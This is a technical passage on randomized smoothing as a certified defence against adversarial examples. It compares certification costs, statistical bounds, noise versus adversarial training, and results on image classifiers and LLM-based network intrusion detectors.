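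*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that part of this loss is avoidable. The Clopper–Pearson limit is more conservative than its stated failure probability requires, because n copies can produce only n + 1 different counts. Adding a random element to the calculation corrects this and gives strictly larger radii, mostly where p_A is close to 1.

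### Results on ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at each noise level, smoothed it at the same level and certified 500 ImageNet images. The table shows the noise level that did best at each radius.

| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

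(The paper's summary table pairs radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. That must be a misprint, since its detailed results give 0% there, and 100,000 copies cannot certify anything beyond about 1.9 at that noise level.)

For a fixed p_A, the radius is proportional to σ, but adding noise also lowers p_A because it hides the features f needs to recognise the object. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 gave 83% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.25 and 0% at 0.5. With σ = 1.00, clean accuracy was only 47%, but certified accuracy was still 14% at radius 1.5.

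In 2019, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images, but others have worked since. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2023 method that verifies the network directly with a single run and reaches 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Their own smoothed classifier reaches 56.1% at that radius, using 2,000 runs per image. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but smoothing still seems to be much more accurate, though it requires more computation.

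### The cost of a query

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. PREDICT, which returns a class without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds per image with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies, and it classified 65% of images correctly.

With only 100 copies, it also abstained on 12% of the images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 raised the share of correct answers by four percentage points and the share of wrong answers by seven, so the extra copies mainly turned abstentions into mistakes.

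Full certification is still slow on newer hardware. In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on A100 cards, again with 100,000 copies. Their ImageNet model was a vision transformer, which is much larger than the ResNet-50 used in 2019, and this probably explains why certification has not become faster. On small devices, certification takes too long to be practical. A Raspberry Pi 4 needed 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

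Many of these runs are unnecessary if the question is only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires p_A to be above Φ(1) = 0.841, and 40 unanimous copies are enough to establish that. But the experimenter can't stop as soon as the count looks good, because each check adds another chance of certifying an input by luck. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every stage of the sampling simultaneously. One construction checks the count after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on. It assigns half of the allowed failure probability to the first check, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on, so that the shares add up to the whole. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a related construction cut the time from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet and from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, with the same guarantee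 and almost no change in certified accuracy.

Saving more computation weakens the guarantee. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at the 2019 speed. They train a second network to predict the vote shares in one run on the unperturbed image, then subtract a safety margin set on held-out images. On four smaller image datasets, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of that from a vote with 10,000 copies. Preparing the second network takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries.

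That result warrants caution for two reasons. The main experiments allow a failure probability of 25%, compared with the usual 0.1%. The safety margin is also valid only for images from the same distribution as the held-out set, and an image that an attacker has altered does not come from that distribution.

Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with the second problem. They also replace the certificate with a single-run test, but calibrate it so that the error rate holds for perturbed inputs. On average, at most 5% of future inputs both pass the test and have an answer that the attacker has changed. The method still needs 50 runs to choose the class before the test, and it approves 56% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, compared with the 70% that full sampling certifies. Using full sampling whenever an image fails the test raises the share to 72% and the average number of runs to 829. Because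 the error rate is an average over inputs, the method gives no guarantee for any single image, unlike Cohen and colleagues' certificate.

Lin and colleagues propose a faster method, which takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image and replaces the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network around the input. But the theorem requires a lower limit on the real p_A, and a lower limit on the approximation's p_A could be higher than the real p_A. I would therefore not treat the method's certified accuracies as equivalent to those from sampling.

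### Failure probability, wrong answers and forced abstentions

If someone certified 50,000 images with a failure probability of 0.001 per image, up to 50 false certificates would be unsurprising. Such errors hardly affect reported accuracies. When Cohen and colleagues corrected their ImageNet results for them, the corrected curve lay almost on top of the original.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If f consistently mistakes noisy copies of a cat photograph for a dog, g gives the wrong answer with a large certified radius. Certified accuracy does not count such images as successes, but a user who receives only an answer and a radius cannot tell whether the answer is correct.

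An attacker can also exploit abstention. The theorem is about g, which PREDICT only estimates. A perturbation just inside the radius can push the vote close to an even split. PREDICT will then almost never return a wrong class, but it may abstain most of the time. If abstaining is itself harmful, the defender needs a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin over the others.

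### Perturbations outside the ball

The theorem doesn't cover perturbations larger than R, so the answer may change just beyond R or never change. The certified set is also a ball in ℓ2 distance, which measures how far the pixel values move, not whether a person would notice.

In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) exploit this gap with a dual-perturbation attack, which makes small changes to the object in a photograph and much larger ones to the background, where people focus less. They tested smoothed classifiers on 32-by-32-pixel images in six classes, using a version of the attack that accounted for the smoothing noise. The limit on the size of the background changes was five times the limit for the foreground. The table shows accuracy under the attack, with both limits measured in ℓ2 norm.

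| Foreground budget | Background budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71.4% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 29.7% | 31.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 6.0% |

These results are consistent with the theorem because the attacks were too large for the certificate to cover. The first attack has a total length of up to √(0.25² + 1.25²), or about 1.27. Tong and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies per prediction, which meant the certified radius at σ = 0.5 could not exceed 0.75. But the attacks left the object recognisable, so a guarantee within an ℓ2 ball doesn't protect against everything a person would overlook. More noise helped only a little and reduced clean accuracy considerably.

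### The difficulty with ℓ∞

Much of the research on adversarial examples limits the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation, which is its largest single entry, so the attacker may change every pixel value a little. An ℓ2 certificate can cover such changes, but the radius it needs grows with the number of values. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 of the 255 steps produces an ℓ2 length of (8/255) × √3072, about 1.74. Certifying this radius at σ = 1.00 requires p_A to be at least 0.96. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, the same change has length 12.2, four times the largest radius in the 2019 table.

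Since Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 so well, some other noise might suit ℓ∞. Two papers from 2020 make this unlikely. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise distribution that guarantees robustness to perturbations of ℓp size ε for every base classifier, where p is greater than 2. They prove that on 99% of the pixels the average squared noise must grow at least as fast as

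$$d^{\,1-2/p}\,\varepsilon^2$$

where d is the number of pixel values, and the remaining factor depends on the gap between the top two classes. For ℓ∞ the exponent becomes 1, so the standard deviation of the noise has to grow like ε√d. Pixel values have a fixed range, and in a large enough image the noise eventually drowns the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a matching conclusion for noise that treats every pixel independently and alike. No such distribution depends on d in an essentially better way than the Gaussian does.

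The word "might" belongs in the first title because the result applies only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier. A method that uses more knowledge of f than its vote shares could avoid this limit. Large images also tolerate more noise than small ones. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the noise and get twice the ℓ2 radius. The factor √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius derived from the certificate does not change with this increase in resolution.

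### Filtering the noisy copies

The proof depends on counting every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies before the vote, either because they fall outside a set of feasible inputs or because f classifies them with low confidence. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting the vote shares of the remaining copies into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. If a filter discards nine copies out of ten and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes, the formula uses 0.9. But the probability that a copy both survives the filter and gets that class is only 0.09, and the proof bounds this second number. The survival rate changes as the input moves, and the formula doesn't account for this.

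Their smallest counterexample is on a line with σ = 1. The base classifier f returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1, where f is confident. At x = −0.1, 18.4% of copies land below −1 and 13.6% land above 1. Class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the true decision boundary is at 0, which is 0.1 away.

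The defender can fix this without extra runs by keeping the filtered vote but computing the radius from shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, the radius is then half the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.184) and Φ⁻¹(0.136), which is 0.1, the same as the distance to the boundary.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula remains valid if the set of points a filter retains is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. The set of images with valid pixel values is convex, so discarding copies with out-of-range values leaves the formula valid. Clipping those values back into range does too, because the clipping works the same way for every input and becomes part of f. The set that a confidence filter retains is usually not convex. In one publicly released confidence filter, Khilji and colleagues found inputs whose label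 changed inside the radius that the usual formula gave.

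## Why accuracy under random noise is not adversarial robustness

The defender measures p_A by running f on noisy copies, but the resulting guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g. The theorem does not limit what f does at any single input, so a noise-trained network used without the vote can have a p_A close to 1 and still change its answer after a tiny, well-chosen perturbation. Before randomized smoothing, several researchers had treated a network's accuracy under noise as a proxy for its adversarial robustness. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with their method, which uses f's accuracy under noise to build a different classifier.

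For an image x with correct class y, the average-case measure is the share of noisy copies that f classifies correctly:

$$\Pr_{\eta}\big(f(x+\eta)=y\big)$$

The worst-case measure allows no exceptions. It is 1 if f is right for every perturbation up to size r, and 0 if f is wrong for even one:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\mathbf 1\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, call these probabilistic robustness and adversarial robustness.

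### An error that noise almost never finds

Suppose the input is a single number, and f gives the right class everywhere except on an interval of width 0.01 centred on x. With σ = 0.25, the interval extends 0.02 standard deviations to either side of x. A noisy copy lands inside it with probability 0.016, so p_A is about 0.984. The vote at x gives the right class, with a certified radius of 0.25 × 2.15, or about 0.54. But f misclassifies the unperturbed x.

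At an input 0.01 away from x, f is right, but a shift of just over 0.005 can make it wrong. The certified radius of g at the same input is about 0.54, roughly a hundred times as large, and g gives the right answer everywhere within that radius. A defender who stops after noise-augmented training has only f, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

Gaps like this contain an even smaller share of the noisy copies in higher dimensions. If the error region is confined to a width of 0.01 in two directions, it contains 0.016², or about 0.00025, of the copies. If it is confined in three directions, it contains four in a million. For a CIFAR-10 photograph at σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies lie about 14 units away, so f could be wrong at every point within 10 units of the photograph and fewer than one copy in 10¹⁰⁰ would land there. As far as anyone knows, real networks don't have errors of that shape,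 but p_A could not reveal them if they did.

Random perturbations can also miss errors that fill a large region beginning close to the image. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that if the decision boundary near an image is flat, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They also tested networks trained to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations around each of those images, up to twice as long as the successful attack, and only 0.17% of the images produced even one error. With perturbations up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%. On ImageNet, where images have many more pixels, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 94% of images, and random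 perturbations up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5% of those.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding random noise is an inefficient way to certify robustness, because the defender may need exponentially many samples to find a single error. This is a good argument against using noise to check f, but not against randomized smoothing, whose certificate covers g and doesn't require the defender to find f's errors. If f's errors are too rare to show up in the sample, they are also too rare to change g's majority vote.

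### Linear classifiers: the vote changes nothing

In the gap example, g is much more robust than f. For a two-class linear classifier they are equally robust, because they are the same classifier. Let f return class A when w·x + b is positive. On a noisy copy this score is Gaussian, with mean w·x + b and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

$$p_A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

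This exceeds one half exactly when w·x + b is positive, which is also when f returns A. Putting p_A into the two-class formula for the radius gives

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The noise level cancels, leaving the ordinary distance from x to the boundary. If w = (3, 4) and the score is 2, that distance is 2/5 = 0.4. With σ = 0.25, p_A is 0.945, and with σ = 1 it is 0.655, but R is 0.4 in both cases. The vote uses extra computation only to measure a margin that f already had. Smoothing can make a classifier more robust only where f's boundary is irregular enough for g to differ from f.

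Even a linear classifier tolerates far more random noise than adversarial perturbation. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that the ratio between the two grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for CIFAR-10). An attacker moves the input straight toward the decision boundary, while a random perturbation is spread over all d directions, so typically only about 1/√d of its length lies in the direction of the boundary.

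### When noise errors do predict adversarial ones

None of this makes accuracy under noise irrelevant to attacks. Ford and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two are closely connected in practice. Their argument has five steps:

1. Noise does not change what a photograph shows, so every noisy copy keeps the original label.
2. Near the photograph, f's errors fill a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary.
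3. If so, the share μ of noisy copies that f gets wrong determines the distance from the photograph to the nearest error, which is −σΦ⁻¹(μ).
4. Trained networks get a measurable share of noisy copies wrong.
5. There must therefore be an error close to the photograph, much closer than the noisy copies themselves.

For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at that noise level is 5.54 from the original, 24 times as far. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they are as close as they would be for a linear model with the same accuracy under noise.

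The distance in step 3 equals the certified radius with p_A = 1 − μ. If the boundary is flat, g's certified radius is the same as f's distance to its nearest error. Step 2 does not hold in the gap example, and the two values differ there.

Ford and colleagues tested the argument by finding, for each test image, the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error within a distance of 1. Most points on their plots, each the median of 50 images, lay close to the line for a linear model, for both ordinary and noise-trained networks. The largest departure was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further from the images than a flat boundary predicts.

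The predictions are less accurate for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance to an error was 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the class "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the attack found that class at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, because another class was nearer than the one the noise had revealed.

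Real decision boundaries are not flat. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives bounds that relate robustness to random noise and adversarial robustness for nonlinear classifiers. These bounds depend on the curvature of the boundary, so the relation is weaker when the boundary can curve more. The relation fails for a network trained adversarially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This network resists small adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary network, apparently because it learned to threshold the pixel values, yet Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network.

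One version of the argument holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of the region where it makes errors. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if f gets a share μ < ½ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean photograph they came from. Although frequent errors under noise prove that other errors are near, rare errors under noise don't prove that all errors are far away.

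Even if the decision boundary were flat, good results under noise would be weak evidence of robustness. At σ = 0.1, a boundary at distance 1.0 gives an error rate below 10⁻²³, which is too low to check by sampling. Classifying a million noisy copies of an image without error would support a distance of only about 0.45. Networks trained on noise make errors far more often than that. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, which corresponds to a distance of 0.31 or less if the boundary is flat.

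### Attacks on networks with only noisy training

Zantedeschi and colleagues thought training on Gaussian noise would work better than training on adversarial examples, because adversarial examples make a network robust in only a few directions, usually one per image, while noise covers many. They trained on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, and optionally capped the network's activations.

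Noisy training appeared to work well against the main attack tested, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. When the perturbation was increased until the answer changed, the average size needed, relative to the length of the image vector, was 0.440 after noisy training, 0.202 without it, and 0.226 after training on adversarial examples from the same attack.

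Zantedeschi and colleagues tested stronger attacks only with adversarial images made on a different, undefended network, which is a weaker test than attacking the defended network directly. With noisy training, accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose from 93.1% to 97.9% on MNIST but fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 77.8% to 76.6%.

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence and ran their attack on it directly. The attack takes many small steps to find the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. It succeeded on every image. Since the attack has no size limit, the distances are more informative than the success rate:

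| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise and capped activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.66 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Training with noise raised the average distance to an adversarial example by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. These gains are real but small. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on random perturbations of length 2.8 (σ = 0.05), but an adversarial perturbation of length 0.66 still fooled it. Ford and colleagues, using projected gradient descent with 100 steps, also found that Gaussian training improved robustness moderately, but less than adversarial training did.

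The more recent *PRBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The network's predictions stayed the same under 99.12% of random perturbations within that range, measured on images it had classified correctly. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, reduced its accuracy to 0.0% under the same 8/255 limit. Larger and newer networks did no better, including a large vision transformer that had 98.04% clean accuracy after the same training but 0.0% under AutoAttack.

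Even a flat boundary can produce such a contrast. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has standard deviation ε/√3 in each entry, and the distance it moves an image towards a flat boundary has the same standard deviation. An attacker can change every entry by ε in the direction that moves the image towards the boundary. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 entries, the attacker can move the image ε√3072, which is √(3 × 3072) = 96 standard deviations of the random movement. An image ten standard deviations from the boundary would pass any feasible random test, but the attacker would need only about a tenth of the permitted change to reach the boundary.

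Gao and colleagues, however, found that noisy training alone did resist their attack. The result depends on the noise level, the permitted perturbation and the attack, and a model that scores zero at 8/255 may still have some protection against much smaller changes.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with a maximum:

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

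Adversarial training searches for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the perturbed image. In *PRBench*, this search takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, which increased the time for each pass through the data from 3 seconds to 30 for the ResNet-18.

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 | Answer kept under random noise, 8/255 | Answer kept under random noise, 0.12 |
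|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude from results like these that adversarial training gives robustness to random noise "for free". This overstates the benefit, because the last two columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and the adversarially trained network has fewer of them. Multiplying these columns by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images classified correctly under noise. At 8/255, this is about 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, nearly four times the training range, it is about 66% for the noise-trained network and 80% for the adversarially trained one. Noisy training is the better choice for someone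 who expects only mild random noise, and it takes much less computation.

Training can also target something between the average and the maximum loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and adversarial training as robust but too conservative, and proposes that a network should be right on all but a small proportion of perturbations. One way to do this is to draw many random perturbations of each image and train mainly on those with the highest loss. In *PRBench*, a network trained this way with 20 draws per image scored 33.45% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but 0.0% against AutoAttack. Twenty random draws are a poor substitute for a search in 3,072 dimensions, and testing with a weak attack can hide the resulting lack of robustness.

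Adversarial training can fail in the same way if its search for adversarial inputs is poor. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 against the one-step fast gradient sign method and got 0.01% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Training against projected gradient descent gave 45.80%. This casts doubt on the comparison in which Zantedeschi and colleagues found that noise beat adversarial training, because their adversarial training used the one-step method.

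Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's method gives less weight to the most harmful adversarial examples to do better on average. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised the share of answers that stayed the same under the highest level of random noise tested from 77.03% to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 45.80% to 32.53%. Across two datasets and two architectures, it always came first at that noise level, but under attack it always came last among the methods trained with a multi-step search.

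## What each defence achieves without the other

Smoothing a network that never trained on noise usually gives a valid guarantee for a poor classifier, because the network cannot recognise noisy images. A network trained on noise but used without smoothing's vote often resists attacks moderately well, but it has no proven minimum accuracy against a better attack.

### Why an ordinary network votes badly

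Randomized smoothing's guarantee is valid for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean photographs is rarely accurate on noisy copies, which are far from anything in its training data.

The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, where d is the number of input values, and its standard deviation is about σ/√2 however large d is. For a CIFAR-10 photograph at σ = 0.25, the length averages 13.9 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell between 13.3 and 14.4 units from the photograph.

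For comparison, Gao and colleagues list a standard deviation of about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 pixel values in each colour channel. Two unrelated photographs would therefore be roughly 0.2 × √2 × √3072, or 16 units, apart. A noisy copy is thus almost as far from its original as an unrelated photograph is.

For an ImageNet picture, noise at σ = 0.25 has length 97. The ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Rusak and colleagues misclassified the median image at a noise length of 39, which corresponds to a σ of only 0.10.

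Cohen and colleagues write that at a moderately high σ, the distributions of clean and noisy images barely overlap, so a network trained on clean images "will not necessarily learn" to label noisy ones correctly. Distance from the training data doesn't by itself make a classifier fail. With a two-class linear classifier, however it was trained, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image returns the label the classifier gives the clean image. Neural networks behave much less regularly away from their training data, so how badly they do there has to be measured.

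A network can fail on noisy copies of images in two ways. Its predictions may be so scattered that no class has a clear majority, and then the smoothed classifier abstains. Or the network may predict the same class for nearly every noisy image. If it classified every noisy CIFAR-10 image as a frog, every image would get a large certified radius, but only the tenth of the test set that shows frogs would be classified correctly.

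### Why training on noise should help the vote

Cohen and colleagues give a short mathematical justification for noisy training. For each training image x_i with label y_i, the base classifier f should return y_i on as many noisy copies as possible. They therefore start from the sum

$$\sum_i \log \Pr_\varepsilon\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon)=y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent cannot maximise this directly, because each copy is simply right or wrong and a small change in the weights usually alters neither. So they replace "right or wrong" with s_i, the probability that the network itself gives to the correct class on a noisy copy. The logarithm is a concave function, and for any concave function Jensen's inequality gives

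$$\log \mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[s_i(x_i+\varepsilon)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[\log s_i(x_i+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on noisy copies, the loss that noise-augmented training minimises. The left-hand side is the log-likelihood of a smoothed classifier that averages probabilities instead of counting votes. Training on noise therefore raises a lower bound on the smoothed model's log-likelihood.

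Some papers word this loosely. Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude that minimising the noisy loss "will maximize" the log-likelihood, but raising a lower bound does not guarantee that. Suppose there are two classes and two candidate networks:

- Network 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 80% of noisy copies and 0.001 on the other 20%. It wins the vote easily, with p_A = 0.8.
- Network 2 gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every copy, so it gets every copy wrong.

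The average noisy loss is 1.39 for network 1 and 0.80 for network 2, so noisy training selects network 2, even though its vote is always wrong. The smoothed loss ranks the networks correctly, at 0.23 for network 1 and 0.80 for network 2. A few confident mistakes can greatly increase the average cross-entropy without changing the result of the vote.

A low noisy loss is more informative than a high one. When f misclassifies a noisy copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of misclassified copies is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. If the average noisy loss on an image is 0.1, f misclassifies at most 14.4% of the image's noisy copies, and the true certified radius is at least 1.06σ. But a low loss on the training images does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

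### Image classifiers with one half missing

Gao and colleagues tested the two defences separately on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. They used a four-layer network for MNIST and residual networks for the others, with 110 layers for CIFAR-10, 50 for ImageNet and 20 for GTSRB. Each smoothed prediction came from a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the input.

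SmoothAdv, the attack on the smoothed classifiers, used 20 steps to search for a harmful perturbation within an ℓ2 limit. The limits were 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for the colour images and between 1.5 and 5 for MNIST, where a successful attack generally needs a larger change.

Gao and colleagues smoothed two networks of the same design, only one of which had been trained on noise. As they raised the noise level, the accuracy of the network trained without noise fell severely at a much lower level than the other's. Its accuracy on clean inputs was already falling when the vote began to provide useful resistance to attack, so there was no noise level at which it was both accurate and robust.

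In another comparison, Gao and colleagues trained every network on noise and removed the vote from some of them. The networks without a vote resisted attack about as well as the smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels. In some of the plots, the two curves almost overlap at both ends of the noise range. They published curves without a table of values, so the remaining differences are hard to quantify.

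When noisy training and voting were combined, adding more noise at first raised accuracy under attack and then lowered it, while clean accuracy fell throughout. To see which of the two limits what a network can learn, Gao and colleagues gave the MNIST digits random labels and repeated the experiment 30 times. The network memorised every training label without noise, but memorised fewer as the noise in training increased, which fits their theorem that too much noise makes some labellings impossible to learn. Voting reduced training accuracy further, but they attribute the basic limitation to noisy training. Random labels are an extreme test, since nearby images in real data usually belong to the same class.

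The finding that noisy training alone nearly matches the combination needs more scrutiny, because the networks without a vote were attacked with ordinary projected gradient descent and those with a vote were attacked with SmoothAdv. If one attack missed more adversarial examples than the other, the networks it was used on would look more robust by comparison. SmoothAdv quite possibly missed more, because it has to estimate its direction from noisy copies, and the comparison would then overstate the benefit of smoothing.

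Only the smoothed classifier has a proven minimum accuracy under attack. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and smoothed at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues reported 77% clean accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Without the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, the same network's true accuracy under attacks of that size could be anywhere from zero to the accuracy measured under the strongest attack tried.

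In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the noise-trained networks that scored 0.0% under AutoAttack had been trained on very weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Stronger noise flattens a network over a wider range, which could explain the resistance that Gao and colleagues found. It could also explain why the vote added so little to that resistance, since a vote changes few of a nearly linear classifier's answers.

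### Language models that classify network traffic

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) makes the effect of noisy training easier to quantify. An intrusion detector labels each network connection as normal or some kind of attack. Li used two eight-billion-parameter language models as detectors, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A template turned measurements such as port numbers and packet counts into text, and the model replied with a label.

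Li added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to the measurements before the template turned them into text, but only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the size of outgoing packets. For noisy training, Li fine-tuned each model on every example and two noisy copies of it. Each certificate used 200 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.05.

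| Dataset | Chance | Model | Clean fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25% | LLaMA3-8B | 20.6% | 76% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25% | Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 33% | LLaMA3-8B | 33.3% | 82% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 33% | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 100% |

Clean-trained models reached about 84% ordinary accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018, so poor models do not explain the low certified accuracies. The 33.3% on HIKARI-2021 is exactly what a classifier would score by always choosing one class. Noisy fine-tuning made the vote decisive. For LLaMA3-8B, the median certified radius on both datasets was 0.456, the largest that 200 copies allow at this noise level, so the vote must have been unanimous for at least half the answers it certified.

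The distance argument explains less here than it does for images. Li's noise affected 14 features on CIC-IDS-2018 and 25 on HIKARI-2021, so its typical length was only 0.9 on the first dataset and 1.25 on the second. Li suggests that language models are sensitive because a small change to a number can alter the tokens, the chunks of text that the model processes.

Results for two tree-based classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM, support this explanation. These models compare features with thresholds, so many small changes have no effect on them. Without noisy training, they had certified accuracies between 37% and 80% across three datasets under the same kind of noise. Smoothing clearly doesn't require noisy training for every type of classifier, but Li goes too far in concluding that only language models need it, given what happened to the image networks.

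#### When two noisy copies were too few

The same fine-tuning recipe failed on the third dataset, RT-IoT2022, which contains five classes of traffic from internet-connected devices. Certified accuracy was 4% for LLaMA3-8B and 10% for Qwen3-8B. LLaMA3-8B abstained on 78% of connections, and its average top-class probability was 0.40.

Li then used four noisy copies of each training example instead of two. Certified accuracy rose to 76% and 69%, and LLaMA3-8B's abstention rate fell to 12%. The extra copies also made training longer for the same number of epochs, so the improvement may not be due to noise alone. But LLaMA3-8B's result on CIC-IDS-2018 fell from 76% to 61%, while the other three results on the first two datasets stayed the same or improved by six points.

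#### Training on one noise and voting with another

Noisy training can also fail if the vote uses a different kind of noise than training did. Li took the LLaMA3 model trained with noise on 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018 and smoothed it with noise on all 25. Certified accuracy fell from 76% to 4%, and abstention rose from 8% to 68%.

The model had never trained with noise on the other 11 features, so this 72-point gap is not a fair measure of the benefit of adding noise only where an attacker can act. For a fairer comparison, Li trained separate models with noise on every feature and smoothed them in the same way. These models reached 57% for LLaMA3-8B and 64% for Qwen3-8B, which reduced the advantage of restricted noise to 19 and 4 points.

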